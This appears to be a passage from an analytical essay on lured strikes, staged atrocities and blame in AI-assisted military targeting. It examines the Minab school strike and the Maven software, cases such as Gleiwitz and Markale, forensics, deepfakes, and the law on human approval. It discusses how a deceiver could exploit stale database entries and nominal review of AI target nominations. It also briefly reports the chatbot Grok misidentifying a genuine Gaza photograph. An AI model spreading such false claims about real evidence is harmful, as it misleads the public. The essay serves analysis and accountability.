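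Central Command could also have ordered target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Legal review would not have helped much because, as Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) points out, a military lawyer relying on the DIA's classification would not have discovered the error. A three-star commander usually approves targets, according to The Washington Post, but in March it was unclear who had approved this one.

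The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalize them, according to a summary in Hindustan Times. But rechecking them might not have required many people. At an hour per target, 63 analysts could have covered 1,000 targets in two eight-hour days. The DIA and the agency that handles satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at each major command, The New York Times reports. Those analysts had other work, and planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. Still, lack of time seems a weak excuse for not rechecking a building that had been in the database for years.

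### What part the software played

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that neither the data behind the targets nor the job of spotting flawed intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Both accounts could be true if staff relied on Maven for checks it was not meant to perform.

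American planners made a similar assumption without AI in 1999. The CIA had wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and The New York Times reports that the planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The United States bombed the embassy, killing three people.

Former military officials told Albergotti in March that people, not AI, were to blame. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake and that an internet search might have prevented the strike. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) compares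 Minab with the American strikes on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and on an aid worker and his family in Kabul in 2021.

This explanation seems right about where the error came from but is less convincing about why nobody caught it. The reports of overreliance on Maven appeared only in September. Just Security suggests that Maven or a similar tool may have "laundered" the old classification, making a ten-year-old label look like the result of recent analysis. That would help explain why reviewers trusted the label, but nobody has published what they saw on their screens.

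It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. The most likely explanation that fits these accounts is that the building had been in the database for years and Maven helped move it onto the target list for the first day.

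### Denials, findings and a withheld report

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. President Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", as ProPublica recounts. Lowell traces this claim to an early CIA assessment that the missile's fins sat too low for an American Tomahawk. The CIA dropped that view within 24 hours, after seeing videos from other angles. On 9 March Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, which it does not. When a reporter asked why he was the only official blaming Iran, he said he did not know enough about it.

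The next day Hegseth said of Iran's leaders that "they fire missiles from schools and hospitals". When The Washington Post asked his office about the claim, the office referred the paper back to his remarks. He was accusing Iran of human shielding in general and did not say that anyone had fired from the Minab school. The UN mission later found no evidence of military use there. The New York Times reports that Trump had instead pointed to the inaccuracy of Iran's munitions. Neither man said that Iran had lured the United States into hitting the school, although that would have explained the Tomahawk and still put the blame on Iran.

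On 11 March The New York Times reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States hit the school by mistake while attacking the base next door. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded that this "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.

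An officer from outside Central Command led a further inquiry and submitted an initial report in April, according to lawmakers cited by Cohen. Central Command then held on to it. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a major strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented and said leaders were in "damage control", while a US official said the outside inquiry was meant to replace the review. That month Trump accepted that old intelligence might have caused the strike, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report".

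On 17 September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly. The mission also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The findings are not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them.

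In mid-October *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. A search of news from 1 November onward found no sign that the Pentagon had published it. A defense bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but this requirement would have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way.

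### Changes since the strike

Central Command has responded by using more AI to check its intelligence. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarizing another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

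These changes address several of the failures at Minab, and a search of public sources would probably have found the school. But Maven cannot correct the official intelligence databases, so unless a person fixes the record after Maven flags a mistake, it could reappear on the next list. Staff who used to assume that Maven checked the data now have better reason to, which could make them less careful about the errors it misses.

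There is no public evidence that the changes work. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a test or an error rate. Some defense officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still feared deadly mistakes. Amnesty International (2026) mentions reports of civilian casualties in a US attack on a wedding on 1 September, in the same province as Minab. It is unclear whether outdated records or Maven played any part in that attack, or which of the changes were in place by then.

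A period without such errors would not prove much either, because the United States has carried out far fewer strikes on Iran since a ceasefire in April. If, for example, one strike in 1,000 hit the wrong building because of an old record, 100 strikes would have about a 90 percent chance of producing no such error, even if nothing had improved. To judge the new checks, outsiders would need to know how many bad targets those checks had caught and how many they had missed in tests.

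### What a deceiver could have exploited

The school's bright walls, public entrances and website made it nearly the opposite of a lure, because anyone setting one would want the enemy to overlook the children. No evidence has emerged that Iran knew the building was on an American target list.

Minab suggests that a deceiver might be able to exploit an outdated record without seeing the enemy's files, by guessing that a former military building was still listed as military. Timing would be much harder to control. The building had been a school for about ten years before the Americans struck it, and they could have struck at night. If lessons take up 25 hours of the week, a strike at a random hour has only about a 15 percent chance of coming during class, even before allowing for holidays.

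A deceiver could not have kept the analyst's note out of the target database or made commanders ignore warnings, but it could have benefited from these other main failures. A false target already in the database when the war began would have gone through the same hurried review as the school. The real base on the same block would also have helped the deceiver. Ihor Matviyuk, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

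The reported warnings at Minab concerned the age of the intelligence, so a recent false tip might not have triggered them. Commanders who heeded every such warning would probably have spared the school, but a planted tip could still have led them to strike civilians. Maven's new comparisons with public information should be a better safeguard against planted tips, although they are likely to protect a school with a website better than a private house.

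All of the reported failures could have happened without deliberate deception. The New Arab reports that one of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, and added that "it was obviously old info". If a strike had been lured, investigators would also have to find out who supplied the false information and when. The target's history in the database might show this.

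### What the publicity achieved

Iran's government publicized the deaths widely. It had cut off the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, so it controlled much of what people heard about the strike. A Minab resident told the Associated Press that all the victims' parents had to take part in a mass funeral broadcast on state television. Iran's soccer players arrived at the World Cup wearing gold pins with the number 168, the death toll given by state media, and its negotiators with the United States called their team "Minab 168". Amnesty International accused the authorities of exploiting the suffering of bereaved families and surviving children for propaganda.

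Iran also used the deaths in legal arguments. In March, Iran's Foreign Ministry argued that the school had been a separate target, citing a call by Human Rights Watch for a war-crimes investigation. In November, an Iranian vice president said that the country was pursuing proceedings in the United States and four European countries over Minab and the killing of its supreme leader, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. That month, VietNamNet's *Iran dọa săn lùng 2 sĩ quan Mỹ* reported that an Iranian embassy had published photographs of two American naval officers it blamed for the strike and warned that Iran would find them. Such threats may well reduce the sympathy that the deaths had brought Iran.

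The strike led to letters from US lawmakers and bills to force the release of the report. DeCamp reports that in September a Republican congressman, Thomas Massie, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited Minab. These were responses to a real American failure, and Iranian publicity may have had little to do with them.

The military effect seems to have been small. The main American and Israeli campaign ended with the April ceasefire, but there is no clear evidence that the outcry over the school brought it about. In November the United States was still carrying out limited strikes and blockading Iranian ports, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026). It has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. It may have come closest when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the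 incident "correlated" with a US attack. The military kept using Maven, with added checks and a larger role for the system.

If an attack that killed more than 100 children gained Iran so little militarily, anyone who lured a similar enemy into striking civilians could not count on gaining more. They would also risk exposure, which Iran did not. The Pentagon has kept quiet about an inquiry into its own mistake, but it would have strong reason to publish evidence that an enemy had planted the target.

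## Staged incidents and disputes over who caused the deaths

Faking an atrocity, or committing one and blaming the enemy, is easier than luring a strike. The deceiver doesn't have to fool any software, get past a reviewer or wait for the enemy to fire, and can choose the day and have a camera ready.

Staging an incident leaves physical evidence that can expose it. If Beta had shot the villagers itself, investigators could have found Beta's bullets, and Alpha's guns would have had no record of firing.

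| What investigators might find | Staged incident | Lured strike | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments of the accused side's munitions | Only if someone planted them or both sides use the same type | Yes | Yes |
| A flight path from the accused side's positions | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| A matching entry in the accused side's strike log | No | Yes | Yes |
| A planted cue | No | Sometimes | No |

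Fragments, flight paths and logs can therefore expose a staged incident, but they look the same after a lure as after an ordinary mistake.

### Gleiwitz and Mainila

On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men in civilian clothes seized a radio transmitter in the German border town of Gleiwitz. They announced in Polish that the station was in Polish hands and left a dead man behind. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, later swore that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the SS security service, had asked for "actual proof" of Polish attacks to show the foreign press and the German public. His statement is in the Nuremberg trial transcript published by PHDN (1945).

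HistoryNet identifies the dead man as Franciszek Honiok, a 43-year-old farmer known locally for supporting Polish causes. The Gestapo had arrested him the day before and did not register him at any of the places where it held him. The historian Matthias Oppermann told DW that the Nazis wanted to convince Germans and foreign governments, above all those of Britain and France, that Poland had provoked the war.

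The raid did not convince foreign governments, according to German historian Runzheimer's 1962 reconstruction, *Der Überfall auf den Sender Gleiwitz im Jahre 1939*. Germany never published a photograph of the body, the dead man's name or a final report. HistoryNet reports that only the first nine words of the broadcast went out and that Heydrich, listening in Berlin, heard nothing. German newspapers ran the story anyway. Hitler had told his commanders nine days before the raid that the pretext need not be plausible, because nobody would ask the victor whether he had told the truth. A deceiver that needs foreign sympathy does need a plausible pretext.

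Runzheimer had almost no documents about the raid, so he questioned Naujocks, former policemen and the station's former manager. He learned that an order from Berlin had replaced the station's police guard a few hours before the raid. The four new guards claimed to have noticed nothing until they heard a shot, although floodlights lit the grounds. The Gestapo arrived within minutes and at first kept the local police out. This pointed to the SS, but how the victim died was less clear. Naujocks swore that he had received the man unconscious and had him laid at the entrance. Runzheimer concluded that an SS security man shot the victim inside the building after the raiders had left.

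The Soviet Union made a similar accusation against Finland that November. Pravda's *Outrageous Provocation of Finnish Warmongers* (1939) reported that Finnish artillery had fired seven shells at Soviet troops near the village of Mainila, killing four and wounding nine. Finland replied that its guns were too far from the border to reach the troops, and proposed a joint investigation. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov answered that Finland was mocking the victims with its denial. The Red Army invaded Finland four days after the shelling.

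Most historians believe that the Soviet side fired the shells. Russian archives later showed that detailed invasion plans were ready by the end of that month, and Soviet newspapers were already full of workers' angry speeches the morning after the shelling. This is good evidence of preparation, but it doesn't identify the gun crew. A retired general said in 1985 that his group had tested a secret projectile at Mainila on precise orders. He died the next year, before anyone could question him further. In the 2010s several Russian websites, some linked to the state, began presenting the incident as an open question or blaming Finland.

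Each government wanted a pretext for an invasion it had already planned. Neither incident resembles the mass killing of civilians that a lure would be meant to cause, and the supposed victims at Mainila were soldiers.

### The mosque in Basra

The American claim about a mosque in Basra, Iraq, involves faked damage but no deaths. According to the Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, Iraqi authorities removed the mosque's dome on 11 February 1991 to make it look as if coalition aircraft had bombed the building. The report noted that the minaret, courtyard building and base of the dome were undamaged. The nearest crater was outside the site and came from a strike on a military target on 30 January.

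This is a good argument that no bomb hit the dome. The claim about Iraq's motive is weaker because it comes from Iraq's enemy, although it is hard to think of another pressing reason to dismantle a mosque during an air war. The episode is also poor evidence that other incidents were faked. Two days later, American bombs did kill hundreds of civilians in the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad.

### The Markale market

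On 5 February 1994 a single 120 mm mortar shell landed in the Markale market in Sarajevo, which Bosnian Serb forces were besieging. It killed more than 60 people and wounded more than 140. Serb commanders and their lawyers have argued ever since that the Bosnian army fired on its own people to win foreign sympathy.

Judges at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal in The Hague for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, examined this claim in the trial of the Serb general Stanislav Galić. Marks on the ground showed that the shell had come from the north-northeast. The Bosnian army held the nearer ground in that direction and the Serbs held the ground beyond it, so the dispute was over how far the shell had travelled. A UN inquiry had said only that it could have travelled between 300 and 5,551 meters. The shell's angle of descent was consistent with being fired from nearby with a weak charge or from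 farther away with a stronger one.

The shell's tail fin provided better evidence. When such a shell explodes on impact, the blast pushes the fin backwards at about 150 meters per second. This fin still buried itself in the ground, so the shell must have been moving faster than that. Local investigators had measured a hole 20 to 25 centimeters deep, including the crater. To favor the defense, the judges assumed that the fin had gone through only 10 centimeters of soil and stones, which would take another 57 meters per second. The shell's speed was therefore at least 150 + 57 = 207 meters per second.

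The weakest propellant charge that could produce this speed would have carried the shell about 3.6 kilometers, even at the steepest descent the evidence allowed. Serb territory began about 2.6 kilometers away in that direction. A witness had also heard a heavy weapon fire from behind a Serb position. The judges concluded that Serb forces had deliberately shelled the market.

Only two of the three judges made these findings. The third dissented in part (*Separate and Partially Dissenting Opinion of Judge Nieto-Navia*, 2003). The UN team had not measured the fin's depth, so the calculation relied on Bosnian investigators, whose side had an interest in the result. But the judges' assumptions left a large margin for error. On appeal in 2006, the tribunal gave Galić a life sentence (Detektor, *Stanislav Galic Denies Responsibility for Markale*, 2013). He still denied ordering the attack.

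The argument continued in later trials. Detektor's *UN Peacekeeper Says Bosnian Forces Responsible for Markale Attack at Mladic Trial* (2015) reports the testimony of a protected witness who had gone to the market after an attack. He said the shell must have been fired from nearby, because the high buildings around the market meant it had come down almost vertically. He also said that a single shell was very unusual. The Galić judgment had addressed both points for the 1994 shell. The buildings ruled out only angles below about 50 degrees, and gunners who had already found the range could hit the market with one shot. Ten to twelve shells had landed around it in the previous four months.

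Another shell killed dozens of people at Markale on 28 August 1995. That day the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, telephoned the British general Rupert Smith, who led the UN force in Bosnia, and said that the Bosnian army had done it to blame the Serbs. Smith later testified that he had heard the claim before but had never seen evidence for it, according to Detektor's *Mladic UNPROFOR Trusted Only Evidence* (2013). The tribunal convicted Mladić in 2017 of crimes that included both market attacks.

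### Accusations of staging as a way to deny killings

Mladić made his accusation within hours, before anyone could have completed an investigation. Such an accusation can be useful even if it persuades few people. Foreign governments have a reason to wait if they think the facts are in dispute, and the accuser's supporters have something to believe.

After Russian troops withdrew from the Ukrainian town of Bucha at the end of March 2022, journalists found bodies in the streets. The Russian defense ministry said that Ukraine had staged the scene after the withdrawal. But satellite images showed bodies in the same places on one street in mid-March, when Russian troops still held the town. Russian officials continued to call the killings staged.

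Real cases of staging make false accusations of it easier to believe. The protected witness in the Mladić trial also said that the authorities in Sarajevo had staged incidents to blame the Serbs. Even if he was right about other incidents, that would not change the evidence about the market.

A force that was lured into a strike would weaken its case by also disputing the death toll or suggesting that the victims were actors.

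### What investigators can establish

Investigators usually start with the traces the weapon left. The day before the 1994 market attack, three mortar shells killed at least eight people in Dobrinja, a suburb of Sarajevo. A report for the defense claimed that one of the shells was fired from only 300 meters away and landed almost vertically, which would have implicated the Bosnian army. The judges rejected this claim. A shell that lands vertically leaves a nearly circular mark, but this one left an ellipse of 35 by 170 centimeters, stretched towards the east.

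Such marks give a direction but not an exact position. A police ballistics expert told the tribunal that his compass readings were accurate to within five degrees either way. At 3.6 kilometers, that leaves a band about 630 meters wide in which the mortar could have stood. This may be enough to tell which army fired if the front line is clear, but it won't identify the crew.

Satellite images can show when damage or bodies appeared. To find where a video was filmed, investigators match its buildings, hills and road signs with maps and satellite images, and they may use shadows to estimate the time. Videos showed that the CIA's first assessment of the Minab missile was wrong. Witnesses can add what cameras missed, such as the sound of a launch, though few see where a shell comes from.

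Connecting the weapon with particular people requires strike logs and orders. The tribunal convicted Dragomir Milošević, Galić's successor, of ordering the 1995 market attack. The appeal judges overturned that conviction because he was in Belgrade for medical treatment at the time, according to Detektor's *29 godina zatvora za dvije godine terora nad Sarajlijama* (2009). They also cleared him of shelling another market because the prosecution had not proved where the shells came from.

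None of these methods gives much evidence of who planted a cue or why. Koševo hospital in Sarajevo, also discussed in the Galić judgment, is an example. Serb forces shelled it repeatedly, but British soldiers told UN officers they had seen the Bosnian army fire mortars from its grounds, and Serb fire sometimes followed within half an hour. Journalists told one officer that shells had hit the hospital during a press conference in December 1992.

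Someone might have fired those mortars to draw Serb shells onto the hospital in front of reporters, or a mobile crew might have wanted a protected place to shoot from. One UN officer thought it "very plausible" that the crews were outside the army's normal chain of command. The judges had evidence from UN observers and years of testimony, but it was unclear on who was responsible, and they could not establish who had provoked the Serb fire. The evidence about the Serb fire itself was clearer. Another UN officer had found damage high on the building from anti-tank or armor-piercing rounds, which would have been useless against a mortar on the ground.

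A planted object would be better evidence of a lure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 1,000 deadly strikes are lures, and that investigators find a suspicious object at 30 percent of the lured sites and, by coincidence, at 1 percent of the others. They would find 15 objects at lured sites and about 10 elsewhere, so finding one would raise the chance that a strike was a lure from 5 percent to about 60 percent. But they would find no such object at the other 35 lured sites. If the cue was a false message or database entry, the evidence would be in the striking force's own files, not at the site.

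### AI-generated images

Fabricated images make it easier to fake an atrocity. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most-watched fake videos had together drawn more than 100 million views. View counts don't measure how many people believed these false scenes of destruction.

Legal writing on fabricated media has mostly been about deceiving enemy forces. *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (Akkuş, 2025) discusses false announcements of surrender or a truce and fake orders from commanders. Fabricated pictures of dead civilians would more likely target foreign voters and governments, who face no immediate danger if fooled.

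Fakes may also lead people to doubt real evidence. Twomey and colleagues (2023) analyzed 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022, and found that much of the misinformation came from people calling genuine footage fake. AI tools can also cast doubt on real evidence without anyone making a fake. In August 2025, the chatbot Grok told users that an AFP photograph of a starving girl in Gaza showed a child in Yemen years earlier, AFP reported.

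The best experimental evidence on false denials concerns politicians. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. This suggests that video is harder to deny than text. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video became common, so video may now be easier to deny than it was then. People may also judge a foreign army differently from a politician they know.

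If images become less trustworthy, faking an atrocity in images will become easier but less effective. Luring a force into a real strike would then have a larger advantage over faking one, because reporters could visit the crater and talk to the families. The same distrust would make it harder for the striking force to prove the deception. For example, a photograph of a turtle figurine in a dead man's hand would look like something an army might fabricate to avoid embarrassment.

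### What the striking force can do

The most useful precaution is to save records before anything goes wrong. For each nomination, the system would need to store the sensor data, the model version, the model's label and score, and what the reviewer saw. Engineers could then run the same model on the same images and check whether the figurine caused the error. If the force had replaced the model without keeping a copy, engineers might never be able to reproduce the mistake.

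Outsiders may suspect that the force has edited its logs. The force could reduce that suspicion by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the targets, and would show only that the records had not changed since that day. Independent experts would still have to examine the files to confirm a lure. Publishing all the files could teach others how to fool the system.

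A force that knows it fired can also say so early, without claiming to know why. American officials did not show this restraint after Granai. A force that first admits the strike and later publishes evidence of a lure would probably be easier to believe, because it would not have changed its story.

There is little evidence on how much a quick response helps. Israel admitted within a day that it had killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen in Gaza on 1 April 2024. Four days after the strike, it published its findings and dismissed two officers. By then President Biden had told Israel's prime minister that American policy would depend on what Israel did to protect civilians and aid workers. The quick admission did not prevent serious diplomatic damage, though a denial might have caused more.

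There is better evidence for helping the victims. A 2019 study by Jason Lyall, who also worked on the survey of Pashtun villages, examined 1,061 incidents in Afghanistan in which fighting had harmed civilians. An American program gave aid after about half of them, more or less by chance. Where it did, insurgents later made about a quarter fewer attacks on ISAF, but attacks on Afghan government forces did not fall. The study tested material aid, so it cannot show whether an admission or apology alone would have had the same effect.

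Another advantage of aid is that the force can offer it before knowing whether there was a lure. The families would need the same help either way, and an investigation into who planted a cue could take months.

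## Whether human approval makes such a strike look legitimate

When a lured strike kills civilians, the striking force may be able to say truthfully that a person approved it, but that approval can mean very little. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, imagine a system that flags a building in a busy neighborhood as a weapons store because of its size, its heat and the activity around it. Missiles hit the building within minutes, but it was sheltering displaced families. Scharf and Bazzy worry that the person's role in such a decision may be only nominal. Nobody deceives the system in their example, but a nominal reviewer would also help someone trying to lure it into a strike.

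Human approval could affect whether the strike was lawful, whom the public blames, and who deserves the blame. These judgments can differ, since the public may mainly blame a reviewer who did everything the law required, and a careless reviewer may escape any penalty.

### The reasonable commander and the honest mistake

Courts judge commanders by what they could have known when they decided. The principle goes back to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway from late 1944 and drove out its people. He said he had feared a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of these charges because, given how things looked to him then, he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary. Today the mistake must also be reasonable, the legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi explains in *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule,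 and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Articles of War, 2023). Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information, and a commander fails this test if he errs because he did not check that the information was accurate.

Historians who re-examined the case doubt that Rendulic believed such wholesale destruction was necessary. The Nazi governor of Norway proposed the plan and Hitler approved it. The prosecutors barely challenged Rendulic's version. A modern court could be just as trusting of a commander who says the enemy tricked him, unless it finds out what the commander believed at the time and what information he had looked at.

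The international lawyer Marko Milanovic discussed mistakes of this kind in January 2020, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) quotes his definition of an honest and reasonable mistake, in which the attacker has taken all feasible precautions to verify the target and honestly believes it is military, but it later turns out to be civilian. Because the definition requires these precautions, human approval cannot replace them.

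Lawyers disagree about whether even a reasonable mistake breaks the law. Some read the principle of distinction as a flat ban on attacking civilians, whatever the attacker believed. Pacholska prefers the view that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent. She cites a 2005 ruling by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which looked for an intention to target civilians, and New Zealand's military manual, under which a decision does not become unlawful if the place later turns out to be civilian. She admits that this support is modest. She also rejects the argument that states show they regard honest mistakes as lawful when they compensate victims without admitting fault, because states pay on the same terms after obvious violations.

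Pacholska tests the role of human approval with an imagined attack. Villagers fleeing an enemy raid run towards a military base after dark, carrying machetes for protection. The base's automated defenses flag them as a threat, and the villagers don't react to the warning lights and announcements. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look, they confirm that the group seems hostile, and he orders the system to fire. Pacholska concludes that he broke no rule if he could not feasibly have done more. In the other, the system fires on its own, and she considers the attack unlawful because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target.

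The sentries matter because they looked at the villagers themselves. If they had only looked at the system's screen and agreed with it, the commander would have had human confirmation but no new information. Pacholska's reasoning supports this, since she thinks it legally irrelevant whether a false identification comes from software or from sentries; the commander's verification of the target matters instead.

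A strike can look properly approved on paper even when the confirmation behind it was unreliable. In March 2019, a US ground commander in Baghuz, Syria, authorized an attack after receiving confirmation that there were no civilians in the target area. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, recount that an analyst then wrote on a secure chat system, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." US Central Command later judged the strikes lawful and any civilian deaths accidental. The unit that had ordered the strike also assessed civilian casualties.

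### What a deceived reviewer must have checked

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to do everything feasible to verify a target covers every stage at which civilians could end up on the target list. A force has to take care when deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing software over slower human methods, selecting the features the software will look for, and locating the person or building. A final check cannot make up for carelessness at an earlier stage. If a force tells its software to treat any building with a certain kind of traffic as a depot, a reviewer may correctly confirm the traffic and still approve a strike on a bakery.

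Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that a force must take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, which may include delay, extra staff or danger to its own troops. So soldiers under fire can be excused for skipping a check that planners who chose the building a week earlier should have made. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* notes that the reasonable-commander standard leaves commanders considerable discretion, so many cases will be less clear than these two.

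Human approval can involve very little verification, as the reported use of Israel's Lavender system illustrates. According to +972's disputed account, officers checked only whether each person the system proposed was male. That check would catch some women listed by mistake but no wrongly listed men, so a deceiver trying to get a male teacher or driver listed could have ignored it.

According to *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, a reasonable decision requires weighing the quality and credibility of the sources, the methods behind the assessment, the remaining uncertainty, and other possible explanations. For a lure, this means a reviewer with a live video feed should at least look at what the villagers are carrying. If the evidence is a tip, he should ask who supplied it and whether that person has a grudge. If it is an old database entry, he should check its date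 and search for public information online. Journalists identified the Minab school that way, as Milanovic points out in a remark cited in a Völkerrechtsblog article. That article also argues that commanders must examine how reliable their AI system is, and that having a human decision-maker present is not enough.

I think a reviewer also has to consider, up to a point, that the enemy may be deceiving him. Deception is an ordinary part of war, so a reasonable commander allows for it when the evidence comes from a source the enemy could easily have influenced. But he can't rule out every trick, and the law does not require him to. What counts as reasonable also depends on what he has been told. If Alpha had learned about the turtle figurines and then put its sentry guns back on the road without changing anything, it could hardly have called a second massacre a reasonable mistake.

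A lure that would have fooled any careful officer also gives the officer who approved the strike a good legal excuse. That excuse is weak if the lure was crude, because a crude lure works only when someone fails to look properly. The deceiver therefore has the strongest legal case when the officer approved the strike with the least scrutiny.

A reviewer who carelessly approves such a strike may not be guilty of a crime. According to one reply in the discussion under Opinio Juris' *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (2014), an honest mistake rules out intent even if it was unreasonable, and reasonableness matters only for crimes of negligence. Hayashi wants the International Criminal Court to require that such mistakes be reasonable, because otherwise a commander could benefit from deliberately not looking. Hathaway and Khan find that several international courts have accepted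 recklessness as enough for criminal intent, though not consistently. A strike can also be unlawful without being a war crime, which is how Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020) assessed the loss of the Ukrainian airliner.

### Whom the public blames

We have to combine the results of the closest experiments on blame, because none of them involves an enemy who planted the target, and none compares the same mistaken strike by a person, by an AI and by a person following an AI's advice.

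Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz (2019), in *AI in the Sky*, asked people about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. The decision lay with a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI. Only 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and 51 percent about the drone. Those who were comfortable held all three to the same standard, and more than 80 percent thought the missile should be launched. But they blamed the human pilot less for launching the strike than for calling it off, and the machines did not benefit in the same way. The researchers suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that justified what he did.

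On that evidence, human approval might make a strike look more legitimate. But the participants knew about the child in advance and were weighing a hard choice. After a lured strike, people would hear that an officer had looked at a group of people and not recognized them as civilians.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Markus Kneer and Markus Christen, 2024) presented participants in the United States, Japan and Germany with a scenario in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine itself responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (James Igoe Walsh, 2015) found that people still held military and political leaders responsible when a weapon acted autonomously, but also blamed its designers and programmers. Removing the human from the decision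 seems to spread blame more widely without absolving leaders.

The evidence on how people judge humans advised by machines comes from driving and medicine. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine. A strike that was lured onto civilians and approved by a human reviewer would look like the second case, because the software proposed the wrong target and the reviewer did not reject it.

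Following an AI's advice can also protect a person from blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who harmed a patient after receiving advice from an AI. If the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. People might be similarly lenient toward a reviewer who approved an ordinary-looking target on the advice of a trusted system, at least in the reviewer's own country. I doubt the victims' relatives would be, and the study didn't test people in their position.

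### Whether the reviewer deserves the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the people closest to an automated system absorb the blame when it fails. She names the idea after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash, because the blamed person protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators received much of the blame even though a control panel light had led them to think a stuck-open valve was shut. A reviewer misled by a lure would be in a similar position, except that an enemy would have arranged the misleading signal.

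Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault for streaming a television show on her phone, but a company that asks someone to watch a car drive itself for hours also has some responsibility for what happens when that person's attention wanders.

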